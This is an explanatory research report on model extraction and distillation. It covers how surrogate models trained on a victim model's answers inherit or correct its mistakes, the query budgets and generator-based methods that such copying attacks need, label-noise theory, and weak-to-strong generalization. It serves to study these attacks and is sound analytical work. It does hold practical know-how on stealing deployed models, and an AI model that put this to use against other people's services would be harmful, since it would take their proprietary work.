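The five identically trained SQuAD victims agreed with each other at 96.9 F1 on training questions, but at only 53.0 F1 on the Wikipedia queries and 41.2 F1 on the random ones. All five perform about equally well on the real task. Much of a victim's answer to a strange query therefore depends on the random seed, and a surrogate that learns the answer is learning something specific to one training run.

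The victim model's confidence isn't a reliable way to detect unsuitable inputs. Shafran and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 victim was more than 90% confident about 59% of random queries.

Agreement between victims is a better guide. Krishna and colleagues ranked a large pool of queries by how well the five models agreed. Surrogates trained on the high-agreement queries were clearly better than those trained on the same number of low-agreement or randomly chosen ones. But, as with the selected chip layouts, selection also changes the inputs. High-agreement queries may be closer to real SQuAD questions, so the improvement doesn't prove that better labels were responsible.

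High agreement between victim models doesn't make their answers correct in any ordinary sense. Krishna and colleagues showed people nonsense questions on which all five victim models had given the same answer. They gave that answer only 23% of the time for Wikipedia passages and 22% for passages of random words. On real SQuAD questions, people gave the true answer 77% of the time.

The meaningless questions used in such attacks have no true labels, so nobody can train a reference model on the same questions with true labels. We can measure how much accuracy a surrogate loses when it learns from nonsense, but we can't say how much of that loss comes from the labels. We can only separate the two effects for inputs that have a right answer, like the CINIC-10 pictures.

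### How far more queries help

If unsuitable inputs reduce accuracy, an attacker might try to compensate by using more of them. Krishna and colleagues varied the number of queries from one tenth to ten times the size of the victim's training set.

| Task and queries | A tenth as many | The same number | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, Wikipedia | 68.0% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| MNLI, random words | 59.1% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
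| SQuAD, Wikipedia | 72.4 F1 | 86.1 F1 | 89.4 F1 |
| SQuAD, random words | 60.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 85.8 F1 |

On MNLI, the gains from more queries soon flatten out. With ten times as many Wikipedia queries, about 3.9 million, the surrogate was still less accurate than a model trained on 39,000 real MNLI examples with true labels, which reached 81.9%. On SQuAD, by contrast, the surrogate with ten times as many Wikipedia queries was only 1.2 points below the victim. On BoolQ, which has a small training set, fifty times as many queries raised the surrogate's accuracy from 66.8% to 72.7%, at an estimated cost of $516.

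With images, an attacker can design the queries to be useful. The method of Truong and colleagues uses no real pictures. It trains a second network, the generator, alongside the surrogate:

1. The generator turns random numbers r into a picture G(r).
2. The victim and the surrogate both classify the picture.
3. The attacker adjusts the surrogate to reduce the disagreement between them.
4. The attacker adjusts the generator to increase the disagreement, so that the next pictures cover cases the surrogate still gets wrong.

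The disagreement on a picture x is

D(x) = Σₖ |vₖ(x) − uₖ(x)|

where vₖ and uₖ are the victim's and the surrogate's raw scores for class k. (The attacker estimates the victim's raw scores from its probabilities.) The surrogate's training makes D(G(r)) as small as possible, while the generator's makes it as large as possible. Adjusting the generator requires knowing how a small change in the picture would change the victim's answer. The attacker can't look inside the victim, so the method sends slightly altered pictures and compares the answers, which takes a great many queries.

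On SVHN, this gave a copy with 99% of the victim's accuracy after 2 million queries. On CIFAR-10, it took 20 million queries, or 400 for every picture in the victim's training set, to reach 92% of the victim's accuracy, which is still more than 7 points short. Later attacks did better. Wang and Luan list one from 2024, DualCOS, whose copy learned only from artificial pictures and was 94.86% accurate, within a point of its victim's 95.54%.

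Soft labels matter far more in these attacks than they did with the victim's own training data. Oliynyk and colleagues collected results from earlier work, including an attack by Sanyal and colleagues that used 8 million artificial queries and reached 91.24% with soft labels and 84.51% with hard ones. An attack by Beetham and colleagues, with 20 million queries, reached 91.34% with soft labels and 78.72% with hard ones. This may be because an artificial picture often resembles several classes slightly and none of them strongly, so the top class alone leaves out most of the victim's output.

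The survey by Wang and Luan lists an attack called TandemGAN at 29.58% in a table of soft-label results, but according to Oliynyk and colleagues that figure is for hard labels, and the soft-label version reached 84.70%.

A few well-chosen queries can train a copy about as accurately as many more queries. Oliynyk and colleagues used the partly trained copy to pick the most informative of their generated pictures. With 10,000 chosen pictures, the copies of the three victims were between 75.4% and 78.5% accurate, compared with between 73.8% and 78.9% with all 45,000.

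An attacker who already has plenty of real data gains little from querying the victim with inputs from other sources. Shafran and colleagues started with half of the victim's training inputs and filled the rest of the query budget with inputs from elsewhere. The extra queries added at most 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on MNLI.

### The surrogate's architecture and earlier training

The harm from unsuitable inputs also depends on the surrogate. BERT was pretrained on English text before the attack, and QANet wasn't. When Krishna and colleagues replaced real SQuAD data with Wikipedia queries, BERT lost 4.5 points and QANet lost 20.7. With random words, the losses were 11.5 and 23.7. Both networks learned from the same victim, so the labels can't explain the difference. A pretrained surrogate mainly has to learn the task from the queries, while one trained from scratch also has to learn the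 language from them.

Pretraining also reduces the amount of data an attacker needs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, a surrogate pretrained on ImageNet reached about 82% accuracy with 1,000 of the victim's training images. A smaller network trained from scratch reached about 50%.

Krishna and colleagues also tried different combinations of the two sizes of BERT, using Wikipedia queries:

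| Victim | Surrogate | MNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 77.8% | 86.1 F1 |
| Small | Large | 76.3% | 84.2 F1 |
| Small | Small | 75.7% | 83.0 F1 |
| Large | Small | 72.5% | 81.2 F1 |

A large surrogate was better than a small one, whichever victim it copied. Matching the victim's size also helped. A small surrogate learned more from a small victim than from a large one, even though large victims are usually more accurate.

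A stronger surrogate can make the loss look smaller. XLNet, a language model that does better than BERT on many tasks, scored 89.2 F1 after learning from BERT's answers to Wikipedia queries, 1.4 points below the BERT victim. But XLNet scored 92.8 when it learned from the real questions and true answers, so the attack's inputs and labels together lowered its score by 3.6 points.

### How the loss divides

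The loss does not divide between labels, inputs and data volume in fixed proportions, but some comparisons show roughly how large each part is. Krishna and colleagues also trained BERT on only a tenth of the real data with true labels, which isolates the effect of volume. The table compares that loss with the loss from using the full amount of Wikipedia queries, both measured against the victim model.

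| Task | A tenth of the real data, true labels | Full amount of Wikipedia queries, victim's labels |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |
| MNLI | 3.9 points | 8.0 points |
| SQuAD | 6.5 points | 4.5 points |
| BoolQ | 12.8 points | 9.3 points |

In three of the four tasks, training on a large amount of unsuitable text with machine-made labels worked better than training on a small amount of real text with true labels. MNLI is the exception, which fits with how little extra queries helped on that task.

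Wrong labels are usually the smallest of the three causes in these experiments, partly because of the inputs used. Many experiments use the victim's training data, where the labels are almost all correct. Others use inputs so strange that they have no correct label. Wrong labels should matter most when the inputs resemble the real task but the victim still gets many of them wrong. This happens with CINIC-10, where wrong labels probably caused at least half of the weakest victim's loss.

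The later chip-design experiment is another such case, because the attacker's circuits suited the test but were unfamiliar to the victim. A reference model trained on true labels for those circuits might well have outperformed the victim. If so, the loss caused by the victim's labels was even larger than the average loss of 0.039.

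## How do a model's mistakes pass to its copy?

A copy repeats many of the original model's mistakes, corrects some and adds new ones. The mistakes it repeats are mainly those that follow a pattern in the inputs, because it learns them as if they were part of the task. Scattered mistakes tend to average out during training.

### The disagreement bound

Recall that a surrogate's accuracy can differ from its victim's by at most the rate at which the two models disagree. To see which mistakes pass on, test both models on the same inputs, and let

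- a be the share that only the victim gets right
- b be the share that only the surrogate gets right
- c be the share that both get wrong

The victim's error rate is b + c and the surrogate's is a + c, so the two differ by a − b. The rate of disagreement, d, is at least a + b, so a − b lies between −d and d, and therefore

victim's error − d ≤ surrogate's error ≤ victim's error + d

This bound holds for any two models, however they were trained. Krishna and colleagues, whose work appears in the last section, copied a sentiment classifier using Wikipedia sentences. The original was 93.1% accurate on SST2, an error rate of 6.9%. The copy gave the same answer as the original on 94.9% of the test sentences, so d was 5.1%. The copy's error rate therefore had to be between 1.8% and 12.0%, and it was actually 8.6%.

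SST2 has only two classes, so exactly one model is right whenever the two disagree, and a + b is exactly 5.1%. The error rates differ by 1.7 points, so a − b is 1.7%. Solving the two equations gives a = 3.4% and b = 1.7%, and c is then 5.2%. The copy repeated about three quarters of the victim's mistakes, corrected the rest, and made new mistakes on 3.4% of the sentences. With three or more classes, two models can also disagree by giving different wrong answers, so accuracy and agreement no longer determine all three shares.

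A student may repeat its teacher's mistake simply because the input is hard and most models get it wrong. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues tested for this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) by training a second student on an independent teacher and measuring how often it agreed with the first teacher. In their image experiments, the second student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. Some of the repeated SST2 mistakes would therefore probably have occurred without copying.

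The bound also requires agreement to be measured on inputs from the real task. The SQuAD copy agreed with its victim at 86.6 F1 on real questions but 59.2 F1 on new Wikipedia queries, so an attacker without real examples would get a misleading figure for agreement.

### Random flips and systematic errors

If an attacker sends 10,000 queries to a two-class victim model that is 90% accurate, about 1,000 of the labels will be wrong. How much these errors lower the copy's accuracy depends on which queries the victim mislabels.

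Angluin and Laird proposed the standard model of random errors in 1988. It starts from the correct label and flips it with a fixed probability η, below one half, regardless of the input. Take a classifier whose true error rate is R. It disagrees with a noisy label either when it is wrong and the label is intact, or when it is right and the label has flipped:

disagreement with the labels = (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R

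At η = 0.1, a perfect classifier disagrees with 10% of the labels, one with a 5% error rate disagrees with 14%, and one with a 10% error rate disagrees with 18%. The order stays the same, so with enough noisy labels, the classifier that fits them best is still the most accurate. But the gaps between classifiers shrink to 1 − 2η = 0.8 of their original size. Chance variation in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so detecting the smaller gaps takes 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many labels. The 10,000 noisy labels are therefore about as useful as 10,000 × 0.64 = 6,400 clean ones.

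Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the theorem behind this. With H candidate classifiers, one of them perfect, a sample of

m ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

labels is enough for the best-fitting candidate to have a true error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) contains a lower bound with the same factor, (1 − 2η)². It applies to quantum learners, which include ordinary ones as a special case, so a cleverer algorithm can't avoid the factor in general.

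A real model's errors follow patterns. Suppose a model mislabels 10% of images, including every cat photographed in snow, which it labels as a dog. If its errors were random, about 90 of every 100 snowy cats would still have the label "cat", and the copy could learn from the majority. Instead, all 100 have the label "dog". The original model fits the full set of labels best because it agrees with all of them, while a perfect classifier would disagree with 10%.

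| | Random flips | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in 10,000 queries | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Worth in clean labels | about 6,400 | no equivalent number |
| Best-fitting classifier | the true one | the victim |
| Error rate approached with unlimited queries | 0% | 10% |

The table assumes that the queries come from the same distribution as the test inputs and that the surrogate's architecture can represent both the truth and the victim. It also assumes that training finds the classifier that fits the labels best, which neural networks achieve only approximately. It treats the random flips as independent and equally likely for every input, and assumes the systematic victim always gives the same answer to the same input. The figure of 6,400 comes from a worst-case theory, so it is a rough guide to the effect of random noise, not a forecast for a particular network.

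Label errors can be harmless in the long run even if the flip rate varies between inputs. Diochnos describes a variant called Massart noise, in which difficult inputs get wrong labels more often than easy ones but always less than half the time, so the right label still has a majority at every input. A fixed victim violates this condition wherever it is wrong, because it is wrong there every time. When there are K classes and flips are spread evenly over the wrong ones, *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) puts the limit on the flip rate at (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes.

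An experiment by Stanton and colleagues shows that a student can inherit nearly all of its teacher's systematic errors. They trained a small network on only 200 handwritten digits from MNIST, and it reached 84% to 86% accuracy. An identical student then learned from this teacher's soft labels for all 60,000 MNIST training images, plus up to about 700,000 images from a related collection. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images, so its accuracy was within a point of the teacher's. The same kind of network exceeds 99% accuracy when trained on the true labels for the 60,000 digits. Using the teacher's labels therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and adding hundreds of thousands of images made the student match the inaccurate teacher more closely.

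The BoolQ results of Krishna and colleagues follow the same pattern. The victim was wrong on 23.9% of questions. The same arithmetic as for SST2 implies that a copy trained with 9,427 queries repeated the victim's mistake on 14.8% of questions and made new mistakes on 18.4%. With fifty times as many queries, new mistakes fell to about 9%, but repeated ones rose to about 18%. The copy became more accurate because new mistakes fell by more than repeated ones rose.

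No training method can reliably remove the original model's systematic errors using only that model's answers. The training data would be the same whether those answers were all right or included mislabeled cats in snow. The method would therefore produce the same copy in both cases, and that copy would be wrong about cats in snow in at least one of them.

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) uses this kind of argument to prove a general limit. The flip rate can depend on both the input and its true class, and the two classes' flip rates at any input add up to at most ρ, which is below 1. In the worst case, every learning method then has an error rate at least ρ/16 above the best possible, however many noisy labels it uses. Requiring ρ to be below 1 excludes a victim that is certain to be wrong on some inputs, but the two-worlds argument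 covers that case directly. Im and Grigas conclude that a learner needs some true labels or strong assumptions about the data. A copy's architecture can act as such an assumption, which is one way a copy can be more accurate than its victim.

### What soft labels preserve

A hard label gives only the class a model chose, so in a two-class problem it carries at most one bit of information. The sentiment classifier that Krishna and colleagues copied gave one string of random words a 76.54% probability of being negative and one Wikipedia sentence a 98.59% probability of being positive, or odds of about 3 to 1 and 70 to 1. Hard labels omit this difference in confidence. With more than two classes, they also omit any indication of which other classes the input resembles.

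Most of the useful detail is in the largest few probabilities. In all four comparisons in the ImageNet experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, surrogates trained on only the top five of the victim's 1,000 probabilities scored within 0.3 points of those trained on all of them.

The teacher's smaller probabilities matter more at a high temperature. Stanton and colleagues show that as the temperature rises, training comes closer to matching the teacher's raw scores, with every class counting equally. A small student may then use its limited capacity on classes that rarely affect the answer, so they suggest a moderate temperature, such as 4.

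Soft labels also change how mistakes pass on. Suppose the victim gives an image of a cat a probability of 0.55 for dog and 0.45 for cat. The hard label trains the surrogate to give dog a probability of 1, while the soft label trains it to give the two classes nearly equal probabilities, so a small deviation could lead it to the correct answer. If the victim gives 0.99 for dog, the two kinds of label are nearly the same. A surrogate that reproduced every probability exactly would repeat every mistake, so the extra detail in soft labels mainly helps the surrogate copy the victim rather than correct its mistakes.

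Training a copy on hard labels instead of soft ones can have little effect on how often it agrees with the original model. When Krishna and colleagues made this change, agreement fell from 94.9% to 94.2% on SST2 and from 82.2% to 80.9% on MNLI, but rose from 72.5% to 73.0% on BoolQ.

### Why a surrogate can fail to match its victim

Even with ten times as many Wikipedia queries, the SST2 copy reached only 91.4% accuracy, 1.7 points below the model it copied. Inherited mistakes can't explain that gap, because a perfect copy would have inherited all of the original's mistakes and still been 93.1% accurate. Unsuitable inputs are one likely cause, but copies often fail to match the original even when the inputs are suitable and the architecture is identical.

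Stanton and colleagues trained a student with the same 56-layer architecture as its teacher on CIFAR-100, adding artificial images to the original training set. Even with the largest training set, the two models agreed on fewer than 80% of test images. The student had enough capacity to agree with the teacher on every image, since it would have done so with the teacher's parameters. Agreement was also low with another image architecture, on ImageNet and on film reviews.

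Stanton and colleagues tested whether different training images would make a student agree more with its teacher, which averaged five networks. They altered the images in many ways, but the best raised test agreement only to 86%. They also split CIFAR-100 in half and trained teachers on one half. Students trained on the other half agreed with their teachers more than students trained on the same half as the teachers, but were less accurate. We would expect this if a teacher's labels are almost all correct on its own training images but contain more of its mistakes on new ones. Stanton and colleagues instead explain that agreement had not improved enough to help accuracy.

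The main problem turned out to be optimisation, the process of adjusting the parameters to fit the labels. In a simplified test with a 20-layer network, the student agreed with its teacher on only 78.95% of the images it was training on, after 300 passes through the data. After 5,000 passes, agreement was still only 83.3%. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a blend of the teacher's final parameters and random ones:

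starting parameters = λ × teacher's + (1 − λ) × random

When the student started far from the trained teacher, with λ at 0.25 or below, it still ended up disagreeing with the teacher on many images. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. The training loss is like a landscape with many valleys, and training moves downhill from wherever it starts, so a student that starts too far from its teacher settles in a different valley. Sharing the teacher's original random starting point didn't help, as test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from an unrelated starting point.

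In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an existing attack the victim's architecture, starting parameters, training data and training settings, but the copy still disagreed with the victim on nearly 6% of test images. Their method uses some of the queries to estimate the victim's parameters and starts the copy from those estimates. It also makes the copy wider than the victim and adds a final round of training on all the queries. This improved fidelity by up to 58.10%. The gain fits the finding that it matters how close the copy starts to the victim, although the other changes also contributed.

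A student that matches its teacher more closely isn't always more accurate. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, Yaşar (2026) found almost the same agreement in every teacher-student pair on CIFAR-10, but only some of the students gained accuracy from distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong correlation between agreement and accuracy gains across several datasets and training-set sizes, even though agreement never reached 100%. These results are compatible because Yaşar's gains were at most 0.21 points, which left little gain to correlate with agreement, and distillation helps more when data are scarce. If the teacher is flawed, a student may also agree with it more partly by repeating its mistakes.

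### Model Recovery Complexity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, tried to predict how closely an attacker could copy a model without running an attack. Their theory assumes a very powerful attacker, who has the victim's training inputs, architecture, starting parameters and full output probabilities, and can send unlimited queries. It also assumes that both networks are extremely wide. Training then changes each parameter only slightly, and a straight-line approximation describes the outputs:

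f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the starting parameters, θ the trained ones, and ∇f the sensitivity of the output to each parameter.

Under these assumptions, Zhang and colleagues bound the rate of disagreement by the sum of three terms. The first is the share of training inputs on which the surrogate doesn't favour the victim's class by a chosen margin. The second grows with the victim's complexity, and the third is a statistical allowance that shrinks as the number of training inputs grows. A second theorem adds the victim's error rate to this sum to get an upper limit on the surrogate's error rate, which is the upper half of the disagreement bound. The proof uses a squared norm where it should use the norm, so the published size of the complexity term is unreliable, but a corrected term would still grow with complexity.

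Their measure, Model Recovery Complexity (MRC), comes from that term:

MRC = Δᵀ Θ⁻¹ Δ

Δ lists how much training changed the victim's outputs on a set of inputs. The matrix Θ records, for each pair of inputs, how similarly their outputs respond to small parameter changes. Suppose two inputs have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 1 with themselves. If training raised both outputs by 1, the MRC is about 1.05. If it raised one by 1 and lowered the other by 1, the MRC is 20. A victim should therefore be hard to copy if training changed its outputs very differently on similar inputs.

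Calculating Θ for all of CIFAR-10 would take more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor, so Zhang and colleagues used 400 images. They then copied 16 architectures from four families on each of five image datasets. The surrogates had the victims' architectures and learned from the victims' own training inputs. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Architecture | Victim's accuracy | MRC | Fidelity | Surrogate's accuracy |
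|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 90.94% | 0.00353 | 81.35% | 80.27% |
| ResNet32 | 91.66% | 0.00405 | 80.88% | 80.77% |
| ResNet44 | 92.41% | 0.00736 | 80.31% | 79.97% |
| DenseNet201 | 94.85% | 0.00181 | 89.69% | 89.26% |
| LeViT-384 | 84.00% | 0.00131 | 72.55% | 72.30% |

Among the three ResNets, fidelity falls as MRC rises, as the theory predicts. But LeViT-384 has both the lowest MRC and the lowest fidelity in the table, so MRC can fail to predict fidelity across model families.

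The surrogates are 5.6 to 12.4 points less accurate than their victims, a much larger loss than in the earlier experiments, which used the victims' own training inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained the surrogates for 100 passes through the data and the victims for 200 or 400, which may account for part of the difference. Without a reference model, we can't attribute the loss to the victims' labels.

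They also tested whether MRC, the victim's accuracy, or both could predict which of two victims an attacker would copy with higher fidelity. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Pairs of victims | Victim's accuracy | MRC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 53.70% | 88.89% | 79.63% |
| Different families | 89.78% | 55.38% | 93.01% |
| All pairs | 85.00% | 70.42% | 89.58% |
| All pairs, CIFAR-100 queries to CIFAR-10 victims | 88.33% | 55.00% | 90.42% |
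| All pairs, hard labels only | 91.67% | 51.67% | 92.08% |

MRC is clearly useful only for comparing similar architectures. Over all pairs, the victim's accuracy alone does almost as well as the combination, and under the more realistic conditions in the last two rows, MRC does little better than guessing. The success rates may also be slightly too high because the data included every pair in both orders. The small network that made these predictions could have been trained on a pair and then tested on the same pair in reverse.

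The theory also leaves out the problem that Stanton and colleagues identified. In the linear approximation, a surrogate with the victim's starting parameters gets closer to the victim's final parameters as the queries cover more of the input space. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments with real networks, sharing the starting parameters made no measurable difference to agreement between the two models.

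The victim's accuracy may predict fidelity so well partly because two accurate models must agree on most inputs, even if neither learned from the other. If both are 95% accurate, for example, they must agree on at least 90% of inputs. Comparing the victim with a student of an independent teacher would show how much of the fidelity came from copying, but Zhang and colleagues didn't do this.

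## When does the copy match or beat the original?

Some copies are as accurate as the model they imitate, or more accurate. A victim's answers don't show which of them are wrong, so a copy needs another advantage to beat the victim, such as better earlier training, better-suited inputs, a second victim or some true labels. The mixed model in the chip-design experiment, for example, had true labels for about 710 placements. Even a copy that beats its victim can be far less accurate than the same model trained on true labels.

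### Text classifiers that lose almost nothing

In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, Chen, He and colleagues (2021) copied BERT models that sort texts by sentiment or topic. They set aside a tenth of each dataset and split the rest at random into two halves. The original model learned from true labels for one half. The copy started from the same pretrained BERT and learned from the original's soft labels for the other half. They also trained copies on the original's soft labels for its own training texts and for texts from other sources. The accuracies are averages of five runs.

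| Dataset | Victim | Copy, victim's own texts | Copy, new texts from the same dataset | Copy, five times as many texts from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 85.53% | 86.48% | 86.53% | 85.82% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.57% | 95.72% | 95.61% | 94.95% |
| AG News, full | 94.47% | 94.54% | 94.38% | 92.26% |
| AG News, small subset | 79.99% | 80.83% | 80.10% | 75.82% |
| Blog posts | 97.07% | 96.77% | 95.64% | 92.75% |

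With new texts from the same dataset, the copies' accuracy ranged from 1.4 points below the victim's to 1.0 above it, and the average difference was less than 0.1. The dataset was split in half at random and both models started from BERT, so a reference model trained on true labels for the attacker's half should be about as accurate as the victim. The average label penalty was therefore close to zero. The copy's 0.04-point lead on Yelp is too small to mean anything, since it is less than one review in a test set of 1,000. Its lead on Trustpilot is about 28 reviews out of 2,767, which is better evidence of a real gain.

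Chen and colleagues suggest that soft labels act as regularisation, discouraging a model from fitting the quirks of individual examples. They didn't test this by repeating the same-dataset runs with hard labels. With texts from other sources, hard labels lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on the small AG News subset, 2.6 on blog posts and 0.7 on Trustpilot.

Training the copy on more texts than the victim had can also help. The Trustpilot copy was 0.4 points behind the victim when trained on as many outside reviews as the victim had training texts, and 0.3 points ahead when trained on five times as many. The extra reviews probably reduced the copy's own mistakes, since they couldn't correct the mistakes in the victim's labels.

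A companion paper, *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), isn't independent confirmation, because it gives the same accuracies, after rounding, as the paper it accompanies, both for the victims and for the copies trained on the victims' own texts. It links the gains to self-distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of an identical one.

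Copies of translation systems can also nearly match the originals. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020), Microsoft's Bing translator scored 32.9 BLEU on an English–German test, and its copy scored 32.4. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with human translations.

### Errors that average out

A copy can easily beat a victim model whose mistakes are random. He et al. added random noise to their victims' probabilities, enough to change many of the answers, and trained copies on the noisy outputs. The queries came from other sources.

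| | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim without noise | 85.5% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Victim with noise | 63.2% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 62.2% |
| Copy of the noisy victim | 82.7% | 92.5% | 89.0% | 81.8% |

The blog copy was almost 20 points more accurate than the noisy answers it learned from. As with the random flips in the last section, the copy could learn the majority pattern. But none of the copies beat the victim without noise.

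An ordinary victim makes the same mistakes every time, but they can still partly average out if they have no pattern that the surrogate can easily learn. This can happen, for example, when the surrogate's earlier training makes the right rule easier to learn than the victim's exceptions to it. Adding a second victim also helps if it makes different mistakes. If three victims are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% if all three make the same mistakes.

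### Several victims and a new domain

*Student Surpasses Teacher* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2021) trained copies on the combined outputs of two victim models and tested them on material unlike the victims' training data. The victim sentiment classifiers were trained on long film reviews, and their copies were tested on short film reviews or financial texts. The victim translation systems were trained on general German–English text, and their copies were tested on laws or the Koran.

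The attacker sent its own unlabelled texts to both victims and combined their answers in one training set, so each text appeared twice. Where the two hard labels for a text differ, the loss is lowest when the surrogate gives each a probability of one half, so neither victim's mistake dominates. The reference models in the last row learned from human labels or translations.

| | Short film reviews | Financial texts | Law (BLEU) | Koran (BLEU) |
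|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim 1 | 87.92% | 74.94% | 23.33 | 9.82 |
| Victim 2 | 89.40% | 80.00% | 24.33 | 10.33 |
| Copy of victim 1 | 90.13% | 83.59% | 23.82 | 10.04 |
| Copy of victim 2 | 90.72% | 88.76% | 25.48 | 10.30 |
| Copy of both | 91.57% | 90.53% | 25.74 | 10.48 |
| Reference model | 91.49% | 97.72% | 38.52 | 19.49 |

Seven of the eight copies of a single victim were more accurate than that victim, and the copies of both victims did better still. On short film reviews, the copy of both matched the reference model. Elsewhere, the pseudo-labels were a poor substitute for true labels. On financial texts, the copy of victim 1 was 8.7 points more accurate than its victim but 14.1 points less accurate than the reference model. An attacker would call that a success, but the 14.1-point loss is larger than most of the losses in this report.

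Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to domain adaptation, meaning that the copy learned from the kind of text it would be tested on. They also cite a theoretical upper bound on the copy's error, but this doesn't explain why a copy would beat the victim. The bound is the sum of the victim's error on its original domain, a term for the difference between domains, and a term for imperfect imitation. The victim's own bound on the new domain has only the first two terms, so it is never higher than the copy's.

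These gains don't require soft labels. In a separate set of runs with hard labels, the copies of single victims still beat their victims on both sentiment tasks, by 0.7 to 5.6 points.

The attack also produced copies that beat commercial sentiment services. On the financial texts, Google's service was 68.35% accurate and its copy 83.85%, while IBM's service was 58.73% accurate and its copy 85.01%. A copy trained on both services' answers reached 89.82%. Adding a second service can lower accuracy if it is much weaker than the first. A copy of Bing's translator scored 35.45 on legal texts, but adding answers from Google's translator, which was almost four points worse than Bing's, lowered the score to 34.94.

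In another test, Xu and colleagues split the film-review training data into quarters and trained a victim model on each. The four victims were 84.5% to 86.6% accurate on short reviews. A copy of all four reached 89.18%, compared with 88.58% for a copy of one victim trained on all the data. On legal translation, the copy of four victims did worse than the copy of one, scoring 22.97 against 23.82. Several weak victims can therefore replace a strong one on some tasks but not others.

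### A stronger model with a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied models trained on labels from much less capable models. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

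They also trained the larger model on true labels, which makes it the reference model. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (surrogate − victim) / (reference − victim)

A PGR of 0 means that the surrogate is only as accurate as its victim, and a PGR of 1 means that it is as accurate as it would have been if trained on true labels. The label penalty is the part of the gap that remains, (1 − PGR) × (reference − victim).

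| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | more than 20% even with very weak victims, often above 50% for the largest surrogates |
| Chess puzzles (choose the best move) | near zero with the smallest victims, sometimes above 40% when the models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% |

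By the same measure, Xu and colleagues' copies of victim 1 recovered 62% of the gap on short film reviews, 38% on financial texts, and only 3% and 2% on the two translation tasks.

The large models may have done well on language tasks because they had seen similar questions during pretraining. Burns and colleagues therefore ran an image experiment in which the surrogates were simple classifiers on top of networks pretrained only on unlabelled images. The victim was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Trained on AlexNet's labels, one surrogate reached 60.7% and a stronger one reached 64.2%. With true labels, they reached 63.7% and 74.9%. The stronger surrogate beat AlexNet by more, but it also lost more accuracy by training on AlexNet's labels instead of true ones (10.7 points, against 3.0).

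How much the surrogate improved on the victim depended heavily on the kind of errors the victim made. In one test on science questions, the victim used only some of the features available to the surrogate, so the surrogate could reproduce its answers exactly, and it improved very little on them. When Burns and colleagues replaced the victim's errors with the same number of random ones, the surrogate did much better than its labels. In another test, they wrote the victim's answer into each question. The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% because the surrogate could repeat that answer.

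Training for too long can also undo the gain. When the surrogate was much larger than the victim, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell within the first pass through the examples. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires true labels.

One remedy is to let the surrogate's predictions depart from the victim's labels. Burns and colleagues added a second term to the training loss (given in full in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2025). It compares the surrogate's prediction with the same prediction rounded to 0 or 1, which pushes a fairly confident prediction closer to the rounded value even if the victim's label differs. For the smallest victim and largest surrogate, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly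 80%. For smaller surrogates, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. For chess, training a chain of increasingly large models, each on the previous model's labels, worked better than training the largest directly on the smallest model's labels.

### What theory says about the gain

A theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a condition under which the surrogate must win. It concerns models that predict numbers:

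surrogate's error ≤ victim's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the surrogate's predictions and the victim's, and the errors are average squared differences from the truth. The theorem assumes that the surrogate can represent the truth, that averaging any two functions it can represent gives another function it can represent, and that it finds the best fit to unlimited labels from the victim.

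A geometric example shows how a surrogate can be more accurate than its victim. Suppose the truth is the point (0, 0), the victim's answer is (3, 2), and the surrogate can represent only points on the horizontal axis. The closest it can get to the victim's answer is (3, 0). The victim's squared error is 9 + 4 = 13, the misfit (the squared distance between the two answers) is 4, and the surrogate's squared error is 9. The surrogate has lost the part of the victim's error that it couldn't represent and kept the rest. If it could represent (3, 2) exactly, the misfit would be zero and the surrogate would be no more accurate than the victim.

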